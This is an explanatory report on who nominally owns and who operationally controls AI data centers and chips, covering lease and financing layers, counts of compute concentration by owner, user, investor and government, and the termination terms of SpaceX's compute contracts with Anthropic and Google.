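# Nominal ownership and operational control of AI data centers and chips

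## What is there to own in an AI data center, and what does it mean to control it?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of several buildings, that supplies power, cooling and network connections to thousands of specialized chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, while others are rival designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The chips train artificial intelligence models and run them for users, and the industry calls their computing capacity "compute". The largest sites draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city and cost tens of billions of dollars, and few companies that want compute pay for all of it themselves.

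The big cloud companies used to own and run most of their data centers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes how that arrangement has loosened. Cloud companies now combine their own buildings with leases and joint ventures, outside investors supply much of the money, and different parties often use the compute, own the assets and bear the financial risk. The nominal owner of an asset is the person or company that holds legal title to it, whether or not that owner decides how it is used. Operational control is the practical ability to decide what runs on compute, to stop what is running, or to give the compute to someone else. This difference matters politically because people who worry that a few companies will dominate AI often count chips by owner.

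### From the ground to the model

Larkfield is an invented site with 100 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers and a different party at every layer. At a real site, one party usually covers several layers.

A land company can own the ground under a data center and rent it to a developer for decades. Some developers separate the land from the building in their own projects. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a stock-market filing by a data center developer, contains a lease in which one affiliate owns the land and a second affiliate rents it and acts as the tenant's landlord.

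The local utility owns the substation and the lines that feed Larkfield. Spending more money does little to speed up a grid connection. *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy* (Bajarin, 2026), an analyst's note that draws on conversations with industry sources, reports that grid studies take six to twelve months and a new substation another two to three years. This wait makes an already connected site valuable, but it doesn't let the utility treat its customers however it likes. TeraWulf, another developer, notes in an energy plan for a Kentucky data center that state law requires utilities to serve customers in their territory, and its supply contract there runs for an initial 15 years.

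The developer puts up the building with its cooling and becomes the landlord. If it leaves the tenant to install the computers, it is leasing out a powered shell, a building with a working power connection. It still has more to maintain than an office landlord, including uninterruptible power supplies and backup generators that keep an outage from stopping the tenant's work (Torys, 2026). Some landlords hire an operator to do this maintenance. *Data Center Lease Considerations*, a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that a tenant's right to replace the operator can be critical if maintenance problems recur.

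The next assets are the chips, the servers around them and the network that links them. At Larkfield, a leasing company holds title to all of it and leases it to a neocloud, a specialist company that rents out AI computing capacity, often from buildings it does not own. At many real sites, the chip owner is a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud or internet companies (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle).

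The neocloud also runs the control plane, the software that assigns machines, users, permissions and jobs across a computing cluster. Who controls this layer depends on the deal. Bajarin describes a leased shell as a deal in which a hyperscaler can own the chips, design the network and keep the work inside its own control plane. In managed compute, by contrast, a provider supplies and operates both the building and the servers. He argues that the shell suits hyperscalers better when they cannot build fast enough, because they keep the compute while someone else owns the slow, long-lived physical asset.

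At the top, an AI lab rents all of Larkfield to train a model. The lab owns its data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), but none of the physical objects on the site.

Lenders, investors and the state have claims on several of these layers. A bank holds a mortgage on the building, and a private credit fund has lent the leasing company money against the chips. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) separates the two kinds of collateral because an AI building is expensive to convert to other uses, while GPUs lose value fast. Investors own the shares of the landlord and the leasing company. The state grants permits, regulates the utility and can take property for public use.

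Servers and networking account for about two-thirds of the investment in an AI data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates the size and cost of data centers, allows $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. On those figures, Larkfield costs about $3.8 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $8.2 billion for a 200 MW campus splits in nearly the same proportion. The land company, utility and landlord together own the land, building and utility works, which make up about a third of the investment.

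### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Larkfield's 100 MW is its critical IT load, the electric power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building use. Data center landlords sell this capacity. The Applied Digital lease sets the tenant's limit at the power distribution units that serve its data halls, and the base rent is that limit times a price per kilowatt. A tenant pays for the load it has contracted, though its equipment almost always draws less, especially early in a lease, according to Adventures in CRE, a real estate education site.

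The grid has to deliver more than the critical load. Epoch AI assumes by default that a facility's peak demand is 1.2 times the power its computers need if a hyperscaler runs it and 1.4 times otherwise, so Larkfield needs a connection of about 140 MW. If a developer announces "100 MW" and means the grid connection, the site can supply only about 71 MW of computers at the 1.4 ratio.

To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated 8-bit computing speed:

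H100e = number of chips × (8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A chip's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its rated speed divided by the H100's. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The total for a site with several kinds of chip is the sum of the H100e for each kind.

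The number of H100e per megawatt isn't fixed, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI lists the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW of computing power and 1,018,696 H100e, or about 1,236 per megawatt. At that rate Larkfield holds roughly 124,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that another site has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 840 per megawatt now and 2,290 then. A 100 MW building could therefore hold 84,000 H100e or 229,000, depending on its chips, so the compute inside may nearly triple without the landlord changing anything.

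H100e measures peak arithmetic, which can grow at a different pace from useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Neither unit shows who is in charge. Epoch AI's site records name a chip owner, who is "not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility", and list the users in a separate field. Its *AI Chip Users* data counts compute by user, since the user of a rented chip is not its owner.

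### The powers that make up control

Control over compute consists of several powers that contracts assign separately, whereas title is a single legal fact. These are the powers to use the compute, exclude others from it, direct the work it does, inspect that work, terminate someone's access, sell the asset, and take it over after a default.

Use and exclusion usually go together, since a lab that reserves capacity gets machines that nobody else may use for the term. The lab may still be unable to pass them on. The *Master Services Agreement* between OpenAI and the neocloud CoreWeave lets OpenAI serve its own customers from the machines but bars it from reselling the service to a third party unless both sides agree. Directing the work means deciding which job runs where and in what order. Under the same contract, OpenAI does this inside an environment for which it alone is responsible.

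A contract can limit an owner's right to look inside its own machines. The CoreWeave contract forbids the provider to access the customer's data except where the law requires it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises in its standard terms to access customer content only to provide the service or to comply with the law. These terms restrict what a provider may do, but what it could see if it broke them depends on the technology.

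A provider's rights to suspend or terminate service vary widely between contracts. AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably finds a security risk or a missed payment, and may end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets it suspend service only on listed grounds, such as a court order, a regulator's binding demand or agreed maintenance. The two providers could therefore have the same legal title to identical chips but very different power over the people using them.

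Both the landlord and the tenant face limits on their power to sell. The Applied Digital tenant generally needs the landlord's consent to transfer its lease, and the landlord may not come under the control of one of the tenant's competitors. According to Clifford Chance (2026), financiers want limits on the tenant's transfers because the rating of a bond that relies on the rent depends on the tenant's credit. Letting the tenant freely transfer the lease to a weaker company would undermine that rating.

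Contracts also define "control" outright, usually by votes, and small differences in wording matter. The Applied Digital lease counts a company as controlled at 50% or more of the voting rights, the CoreWeave contract only above 50%. An equal joint venture thus has two controllers by the first definition and none by the second. A tax abatement agreement in Haskell County, Texas, adds an alternative test, the right to direct a company's management or operation, which can catch a manager with no shares at all. (Laws on beneficial ownership, the question of who ultimately stands behind an asset, have tests of their own.)

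All of these tests concern companies. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) covers the machinery. It distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, decide, check the decision and act on it within physical limits. The paper makes an engineering argument and does not measure who has these abilities, but it adds a fact the contract definitions leave out, that a party with every legal right to a chip still cannot use it without electricity and cooling.

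### Today, in 90 days, after a default

Some of these powers are used every day, while others take effect only after an event such as a missed payment, the end of a notice period or an emergency order. A lender with a claim on the chips has no say in today's training runs, but may own the chips next year if the borrower misses payments. An account of who controls Larkfield should therefore include the lender as a potential controller rather than a current one.

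Suppose the neocloud's building lease follows the Applied Digital lease, the lab's contract follows CoreWeave's, and both have years to run. For the 90-day column, suppose also that nobody has broken a contract.

| Party and what it holds | Could stop today | Could stop within 90 days | Could do after a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land company: the ground | Nothing | Nothing | End the ground lease if the landlord defaults, leaving a paying tenant in place |
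| Utility: substation and lines | The power supply, physically; lawfully only in cases such as a grid emergency | The same | Disconnect a customer that does not pay, after notice |
| Landlord: building, cooling, backup power, doors | Power and cooling, physically; the lease forbids it | The same | End the lease, after notice, if the neocloud stops paying rent |
| Leasing company: title to the chips | Nothing | Nothing | Reclaim the chips if the neocloud stops paying for them |
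| Neocloud: possession of the chips, control plane | Every job, technically; lawfully only on listed grounds | The same | Cut off a lab that stops paying and rent to another |
| AI lab: model, data, right of use | Its own work | Its own work, while still paying | Leave with its model and data if the neocloud fails to deliver |
| Lenders: claims on building and chips | Nothing | Nothing | Seize and sell the collateral |
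| State: public authority | Work that a court or regulator orders stopped | The same, and it could begin to take the site | Act with or without a default |

Leaving the state aside, four parties can halt work at Larkfield on an ordinary day: the utility, the landlord, the lab and the neocloud. None of them holds title to the chips. The leasing company, which is the nominal owner of 124,000 H100e, cannot stop any job. The utility and the landlord can only turn things off, and the landlord would breach its lease by doing so. The lab can stop or change its own work. The neocloud has the strongest operational control on the site because only it could give the machines to somebody else the same afternoon, although its contract with the lab forbids it to use most of that control.

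The 90-day column is nearly empty because of the contracts chosen. If the lab had signed up on AWS's standard terms, the neocloud could drop the lab as a customer in 30 days without giving a reason. Some rights in this column also have little practical value. For example, the Applied Digital tenant may end its lease early for convenience, but only if it first pays all the base rent for the remaining years.

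The effects of a default depend on who defaults. If the lab stops paying, the neocloud can cut it off and look for another customer. If it finds none, it will soon miss its own payments, and then the landlord can end the lease and the leasing company can reclaim the chips. The landlord cannot keep the chips to cover unpaid rent, because landlords under this kind of lease waive any lien on the tenant's equipment. The leasing company would then have tens of thousands of chips but no powered building to run them in. If the landlord instead stops paying its bank, the bank can foreclose and sell the building, but it has agreed to respect the lease of a tenant that is not in default. The neocloud would then pay rent to the new owner, and the lab's training run could continue.

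## How much does concentration change with who is counted?

A count by owner would give all of Larkfield's 124,000 H100e to the leasing company, while a count by user would give them to the lab. The same choice affects how concentrated the world's AI compute appears. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five companies own about 71% of that stock, but the five AI labs that Epoch AI tracks use only about 31% of it. Unless otherwise stated, the percentages below are shares of those 20 million.

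### Counting by owner

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs.

Epoch AI derives these figures from sales. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. It credits all of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips through 2025 to the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the stock, are harder to divide. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch splits this half using analysts'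 estimates, such as Bloomberg's figure of 19% of Nvidia's total revenue for Microsoft, and checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from 11% to about 13%, because keeping it at 11% would have meant that Meta was spending a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia's products during an AI building boom.

A further correction turns dollars into chips. Hyperscalers account for about half of Nvidia's market (h = 0.5) and pay roughly 5 to 10% less than other customers (d = 0.05 to 0.1). Compared with the average dollar spent on Nvidia chips, a hyperscaler's dollar therefore buys more by a factor of

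(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

or between 1.03 and 1.06. The combined share of the five companies is firmer than the split between them, because Nvidia's statements to investors constrain the sum, while much of the evidence on each company dates from 2024.

An earlier Epoch AI post put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. A double-counting error can explain the difference. According to Epoch AI's changelog for April 15, 2026, the model had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so it counted about a million H100e twice. If the five companies own 14.2 million H100e, reducing the total from 21 million to 20 million raises their share from 68% to 71%.

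Chinese buyers own just over 5% of the stock, the neocloud CoreWeave about 4%, and xAI (now owned by SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) about 3%. Everyone else owns roughly 17%. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of that share, and the rest belongs to companies such as Tesla and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Part of it falls under what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the United States. These projects supplied 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

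The "owner" in this data isn't always the nominal owner. Epoch AI wants to show which companies control compute, and it assigns chips informally. For example, it credits xAI with all of Colossus 2, although outside investors own part of it. It might similarly credit Larkfield's chips to the neocloud, which doesn't legally own them.

However, counting by owner assigns rented chips to the company that rents them out, which can understate the hyperscalers' position. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If revenue is proportional to capacity, Microsoft was renting about 0.6 million H100e, or 3% of the world total, that is counted under CoreWeave.

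### Counting by user

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute each of five labs was using as of December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% |
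| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to critical IT load, but it allows a 10% chance that they cover the whole facility, which would lower the estimate. It also allows for rounding and errors in OpenAI's number, and arrives at a median of 1.95 GW.

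The next step is to work out which chips used that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so the model assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling shortly before. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts once its share of the server and other computing equipment is included. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the rated speed. A megawatt therefore holds about 690 H100e of the older chip or 1,210 of the newer one. OpenAI's mix, which also includes some older and weaker chips, works out at about 892:

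1,950 MW × 892 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

A separate model uses spending instead of power. It is based on dividing the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by the hourly price of renting a chip, and its estimate is 1.64 million H100e, with a wider interval.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic, a direct rival, had 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the gap.

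Google DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate because it has to be separated from the rest of Google's. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the 5 million H100e Google owns were running, and attributes 46% of those to DeepMind. Google's finance chief has disclosed that about half of the company's machine learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of that half, mainly for Gemini models that businesses use, and 57% of the other half, but says these percentages involve a lot of guesswork. Meta's compute is similarly hard to divide, because recommendation systems for posts and advertisements use perhaps half of its chips.

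OpenAI's lead therefore depends on counting labs rather than whole companies. By the same median estimates, Google kept about 2.3 million running H100e for its own work after serving cloud customers, and Meta had about 1.8 million including what it rented, both more than OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their own compute for AI, but nobody outside the companies seems to know how much.

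OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. Together they use 2.9 million H100e, about 15% of the world total. They depend heavily on the five hyperscalers, but even if all of that compute came from those companies, it would be only a fifth of what the hyperscalers own.

The labs' estimates cover only chips in operation, while the 20 million includes chips still in transit or waiting for installation. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 and the five labs used 38% of them. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were running. The slower installation would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, but the five labs' share would still rise to around 47%.

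### When a cloud partner runs the lab's model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models from OpenAI or Anthropic through their own cloud services. When a customer uses Claude this way, Anthropic's model runs on the cloud company's machines. It isn't obvious whether to count this compute as the lab's or the cloud company's. The lab may earn money from it, but Epoch AI notes that the lab may be unable to switch those machines to research.

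The published estimates treat the two labs differently because the labs' contracts differ. Anthropic pays for the computing and books all of the revenue, so its total includes these machines, which make up roughly 10% of that total. OpenAI did not pay for the machines that Microsoft used to serve its models, and before 2026 it booked only 20% of the revenue, so its total probably excludes them. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%.

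The published medians give OpenAI about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, but they don't apply the same rule to the hosted machines for both labs. Including these machines in both totals raises the ratio to about 1.8 (2.18 million against 1.19 million), while excluding them from both raises it to about 1.6 (1.74 million against 1.07 million).

A count of operational control should exclude these machines from the lab's total, because the cloud partner decides what else to use them for, but a count of how widely the lab's models run should include them. Revenue is a poor measure of either. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of the revenue from serving OpenAI's models, though Microsoft's machines still run them.

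### Counting by investor

An investor count attributes chips to whoever financed them. Suppose Larkfield's servers and network cost $2.6 billion. The leasing company borrowed $1.95 billion from a private credit fund and raised the other $650 million by selling shares. A pension fund bought 80% of the shares, and the firm that manages the leasing company bought 20%, but only the manager's shares carry votes.

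| Investor | By equity share | By debt | By voting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | 99,200 H100e | 0 | 0 |
| Manager | 24,800 H100e | 0 | 124,000 H100e |
| Private credit fund | 0 | 124,000 H100e | 0 |

Every column adds up to 124,000 H100e, but each ranks a different investor first. Equity shows who gains if the chips earn more than expected, debt shows who has lent against them, and votes show who can replace the directors or approve a sale. An analyst who pooled debt and equity by the money each party put in would assign 93,000 H100e to the credit fund, 24,800 to the pension fund and 6,200 to the manager.

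Real deals are harder to divide among the companies involved. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than 1 GW of TPU systems. The buyer is AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (SPV), meaning a company created to hold one set of assets, contracts and debts apart from its sponsors. Lenders led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion, and the SPV leases the racks to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which designs the chips with Google, supports $30 billion of the debt with a backstop, a promise to pay or take over the contract if the main party fails to. Its exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion. Counting by debt would assign Broadcom no share because it has lent nothing, even though it carries much of the risk.

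This deal also makes owners harder to count. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy TPUs directly and to own 10 to 20% of the year's output. Under the later financing, which probably covers much the same chips, Anthropic leases them, although it could still count as their owner under an informal definition of ownership. Calculating a world total by investor would require the share registers and loan agreements behind many such vehicles, and those documents are mostly private.

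### Counting by government

A government has authority over data centers on its territory and can also give orders to companies based in its country, including orders about machines abroad. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's position into three levels: the compute on its soil, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. The paper covers nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centers), spread over 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had hardware for training models. These counts show where the cloud companies are present, but they can't be used to rank countries by compute because a small region counts as much as a huge one.

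Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. As of March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of these systems' computing performance and China 15%. Companies owned 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, so governments now influence AI compute mostly through law and contracts and seldom as owners. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) similarly reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and that the European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute.

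Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity, though they believe the overall distribution is representative. It includes few of Google's TPUs, which is a large gap because Google owns a quarter of all compute. It also measures 16-bit speed, while H100e measures 8-bit speed, so the dataset's percentages don't convert directly into shares of the 20 million H100e.

The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI bring the American share to at least 78% when machines are counted by their owner's home country. That is close to the 75% share by location, but the two figures cover different sets of machines. An Amazon data center in Frankfurt, for example, counts as American by owner but German by location.

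*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, American-operated projects made up 56% of the investment.

By a rough calculation from these results, the US government has some legal claim on about 87% of the world's AI compute, through either territory or the operator. This assumes that a quarter of AI compute is outside the United States and that American companies operate 48% of that quarter. If they operate none of the 15% in China, the figure is about 80%. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment in their data. As Richardson and colleagues stress, a legal claim isn't the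 same as control. A government also has to enforce the claim, often with the company's cooperation and against another state's competing claims.

The American share is highest when chips are counted by designer. Epoch AI includes all of Huawei's AI chips in the share owned by Chinese buyers, which is just over 5% of the total stock, so American companies designed roughly 95% or more. This gives Washington more influence over the chips a country wants to buy next than over the ones it already runs.

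China's share varies most with the definition. The 5% covers only chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the share to between 7% and 13%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes foreign chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of the world total. Cloud companies own the rented chips in that figure, so a count by owner already includes them.

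### Putting the counts on one denominator

| Who gets the chips | Share of 20 million H100e | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, as owners | 71% | Who buys the chips and chooses which customers get them? |
| Five AI labs, as users | 31% | How much compute can these labs put into their models? |
| Investors | No world total | Who gains or loses money on the chips, or votes on their sale? |
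| American companies, as owners | At least 78% | How much could the US government reach through its own companies? |
| Chinese companies, as official buyers | Just over 5% | How much has China bought openly? |
| Chinese companies, by any form of access | 14% | How much can Chinese developers use? |

Most of the 15% of AI compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use is already in the hyperscalers' 71%, because the labs rent it from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Adding the two shares would count those chips twice and overstate the seven companies' combined share at 86%. Longer rental chains can cause a chip to be counted more than twice. CoreWeave can own a chip and rent it to Microsoft, which then rents it to a lab, and all three might include it when they describe their capacity. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by assigning each Nvidia chip to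 its owner or operator and leaving tenants out.

Overlap between governments is different because Germany and the United States may both have a real legal claim on the Frankfurt data center. Shares that add up to more than 100% are therefore correct if the question is who could assert authority.

A company's share also depends on whether its holdings and the world total are measured on the same date, because the stock grows so fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates growth of about 3.3 times a year. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, which is 7% of the December 2025 world total. At that growth rate, the world total would have reached about 36 million by mid-2026, which would put SpaceX's share closer to 4%.

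The labs' own shares are changing too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, about threefold a year, so Anthropic has probably closed part of the gap since December, helped by capacity it now rents from SpaceX.

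## What does a lab that rents compute control, and who can cut it off?

A count by user includes the machines Anthropic rents from SpaceX in Anthropic's total, although either company can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice. Machines that a cloud company has committed to provide for years count the same. A lab's share of world compute therefore includes both capacity it can rely on and capacity it could lose within months, depending on the contract.

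### The clauses that divide control

A lab can rent dedicated capacity, meaning particular machines that serve nobody else during the rental term, or draw on a pool that the provider shares among many customers. The lab at Larkfield has dedicated machines and can run a training job for three months without asking anyone. A customer of a pool gets whatever capacity is available, and when demand exceeds supply, the provider decides whom to serve first.

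Under an exclusivity agreement, a provider may promise a whole site to one lab, or a lab may promise to buy all its compute from one provider. The second promise lets the provider set the pace at which the lab grows. A right of first refusal restricts the lab less. When the lab wants new capacity, it must offer the business to its existing provider first, and may go elsewhere only if that provider declines. The provider doesn't have to build anything, but it learns the lab's plans and can match a rival's offer.

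Under a take-or-pay term, the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. If Larkfield's lab agrees to pay $150 million a month but uses only 60% of the machines, it still owes the full amount, and each hour of computing it uses costs two-thirds more than it would at full use. In return, the provider can't take back the idle 40%. Lenders like these terms because the provider's income depends on the lab's solvency rather than its workload.

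A lab usually has to start paying when the machines arrive, so contracts also set delivery deadlines. If the provider is late, the lab may get a lower fee or the right to end the contract. These terms protect the lab's money better than its research, because the delay still holds up training and replacement machines are hard to find in a shortage.

An acceptable-use policy lists what customers may not do with the machines, such as attacking other networks, and a suspension clause lets the provider halt service after a breach. The provider's power under these terms depends on who judges whether a breach has occurred, whether the customer gets time to fix it, and whether the provider may suspend the whole account or only stop one job.

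Assignment clauses govern transfers of the contract. If a lab has no right to object, a competitor could buy the company running its machines. A lab that may not assign its own contract can't pass on capacity it no longer needs.

Termination matters most for how long control lasts. Either side can normally end a contract after a serious breach by the other, and some contracts also allow termination for convenience, which requires no reason at all. A provider with that right hardly needs an acceptable-use policy if it can wait out the notice period. For the lab, the capacity is secure only until the first date on which the provider could leave:

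secure period = initial period without termination rights + notice period

A lab that leaves as early as it can must pay at most the monthly fee times the number of months in the secure period. This is often a small part of the total reported in headlines.

### When a cloud service is a lease

Accountants have their own test of who controls a rented machine, because companies must put most leases on their balance sheets but not most service contracts. Under the US standard, ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment, even if the contract is called a "cloud services agreement". The international standard, IFRS 16, applies nearly the same test.

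The asset must be specific, such as a named hall of servers. It doesn't count as identified if the supplier can swap it for another throughout the term and would profit from doing so, though replacing a broken server doesn't count as a swap. The customer must also have the right to substantially all of the economic benefit from using the asset, and must decide how and for what purpose it is used. If the contract fixes those decisions in advance, the customer can still meet this last requirement by operating the asset or by having designed it.

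IFRS 16 illustrates the difference between a lease and a service with an undersea cable of 15 optical fibers. A customer that rents three particular fibers and decides what to send through them has a lease. If the customer instead buys capacity equal to three fibers, it has a service, because the supplier chooses which fibers carry the data.

Larkfield's lab resembles the first customer. It has every machine on the site and chooses the jobs, so its contract is probably a lease, even though the neocloud maintains the servers and runs the control plane. If the neocloud kept 30% of the machine time to sell to others, the lab would no longer receive substantially all of the benefit from the site. The test also shows that accountants have long accepted that control over use can pass to a customer without title changing hands.

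Under ASC 842, a lab can have full control of a huge cluster for a few months without any lease appearing among its assets. A customer may keep leases of 12 months or less off its balance sheet, and the standard counts only the period that the parties can enforce. When both can leave without a significant penalty, that period ends with the notice period.

### Anthropic and SpaceX

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, which comes to more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built the site to train Grok, a rival to Anthropic's Claude, and SpaceX acquired it along with xAI. SpaceX calls its arrangements of this kind cloud services contracts, but this one might count as a lease. Taking all the capacity meets one part of the lease test, though it isn't clear from the published terms whether SpaceX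 may substitute other machines.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's first public prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares both companies' later filings. The final prospectus of June 12 described about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and its larger successor, Colossus 2, and added an initial three-month period in which neither company could give notice. The companies had signed on May 3, so the earliest either could leave by giving notice was early November, about six months later.

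Anthropic's registration statement of October 26 describes a much larger deal. After several amendments, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, when the last of the capacity was due. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, the same 90 days' notice applies, so the agreements can end between April and the end of June 2027 at the earliest.

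The amendments delayed SpaceX's first possible exit by at least five months, but they did not turn the arrangement into a three-year commitment. Even if SpaceX billed the full $3.1 billion for every month from October 2026 through June 2027, Anthropic would owe about $28 billion, less than a quarter of $120.5 billion, before it could be free of both agreements.

When SpaceX's compute deal with Anthropic became public, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The press release contained no such clause, and it was unclear whether the contract did (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). On May 28, Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short lease term and might also need the machines back if compute became very scarce, though it would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" (The Next Web, *Musk walks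 back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

He also described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, which would secure the machines for about 270 days. The June prospectus supports a total of only 180 days, three months plus the notice period.

The terms the companies have described to investors do not list harm to humanity or a shortage as grounds for termination. From January 2027, however, SpaceX can give notice of termination for any reason, including a dangerous model, a shortage or a better offer. To act faster, it would need another ground, such as an acceptable-use clause broad enough to cover harm, and the published summaries include none. As of December 2026, no published term lets SpaceX reclaim the machines before April 2027 while Anthropic keeps paying.

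The claim about scarcity also fits poorly with what SpaceX told investors in May. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* quotes the company's statement that it had enough capacity for its own models and for these contracts. Both claims can be true if demand for Grok later grows. The right to end a contract on notice is also useful to a supplier that doesn't want to use the machines itself, because it lets the supplier renegotiate the price. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that Musk said in June the parties might renew at a lower, equal or higher price, or not at all.

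### Google as SpaceX's customer

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but in June 2026 it too agreed to rent from SpaceX. The contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that if SpaceX missed a September 30 delivery deadline, Google could, after a one-month grace period, terminate the contract or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. Google also keeps ownership of its models and data, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

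| Term | Anthropic, as of June | Anthropic, as of October | Google, as of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Total if the contract runs to its end | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
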